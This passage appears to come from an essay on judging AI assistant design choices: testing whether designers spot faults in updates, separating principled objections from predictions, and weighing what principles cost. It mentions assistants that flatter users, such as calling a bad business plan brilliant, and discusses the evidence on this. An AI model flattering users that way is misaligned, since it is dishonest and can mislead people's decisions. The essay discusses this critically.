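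A company could test how well designers spot faults in an update by having them write down, before each launch, what faults they see and how sure they are. Months later, other staff could look for those faults in users' conversations, including after launches that drew no objections. If an objection had stopped an update, the company could have the rejected model answer old conversations and check those answers instead. The company could then estimate how often the objections were right and how many faults the designers had missed. A quiz about A/B results cannot measure this ability, because participants predict only which version will win on an existing metric.

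Designers can also rule something out on principle, without predicting how users will react. For example, they may decide that an assistant must not call a bad business plan brilliant. If an A/B test showed that users loved such praise, that would not prove the designers wrong. A poor record of predicting click rates is also weak evidence about whether their principles are sound.

But arguments from principle often include a prediction. A designer might oppose flattery because it is dishonest, or because it pushes people towards more extreme decisions. The second reason is a prediction about users, and Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment is evidence against it, at least for ordinary chatbots and decisions like the 30 they studied. The first does not depend on how people respond. Designers should say which kind of reason they are giving, because a prediction needs testing even when it supports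 a good principle.

Experiments can also measure what a company gives up by following a principle. Microsoft tested moving advertisements from before its online videos to after them. Users' return rate rose by just over 2%, but the number of advertisements shown fell by more than half, and the company judged the gain too small to make up for the loss. An assistant's developer could measure how many daily users it would lose by banning teasers at the end of answers, and still decide to ban them.
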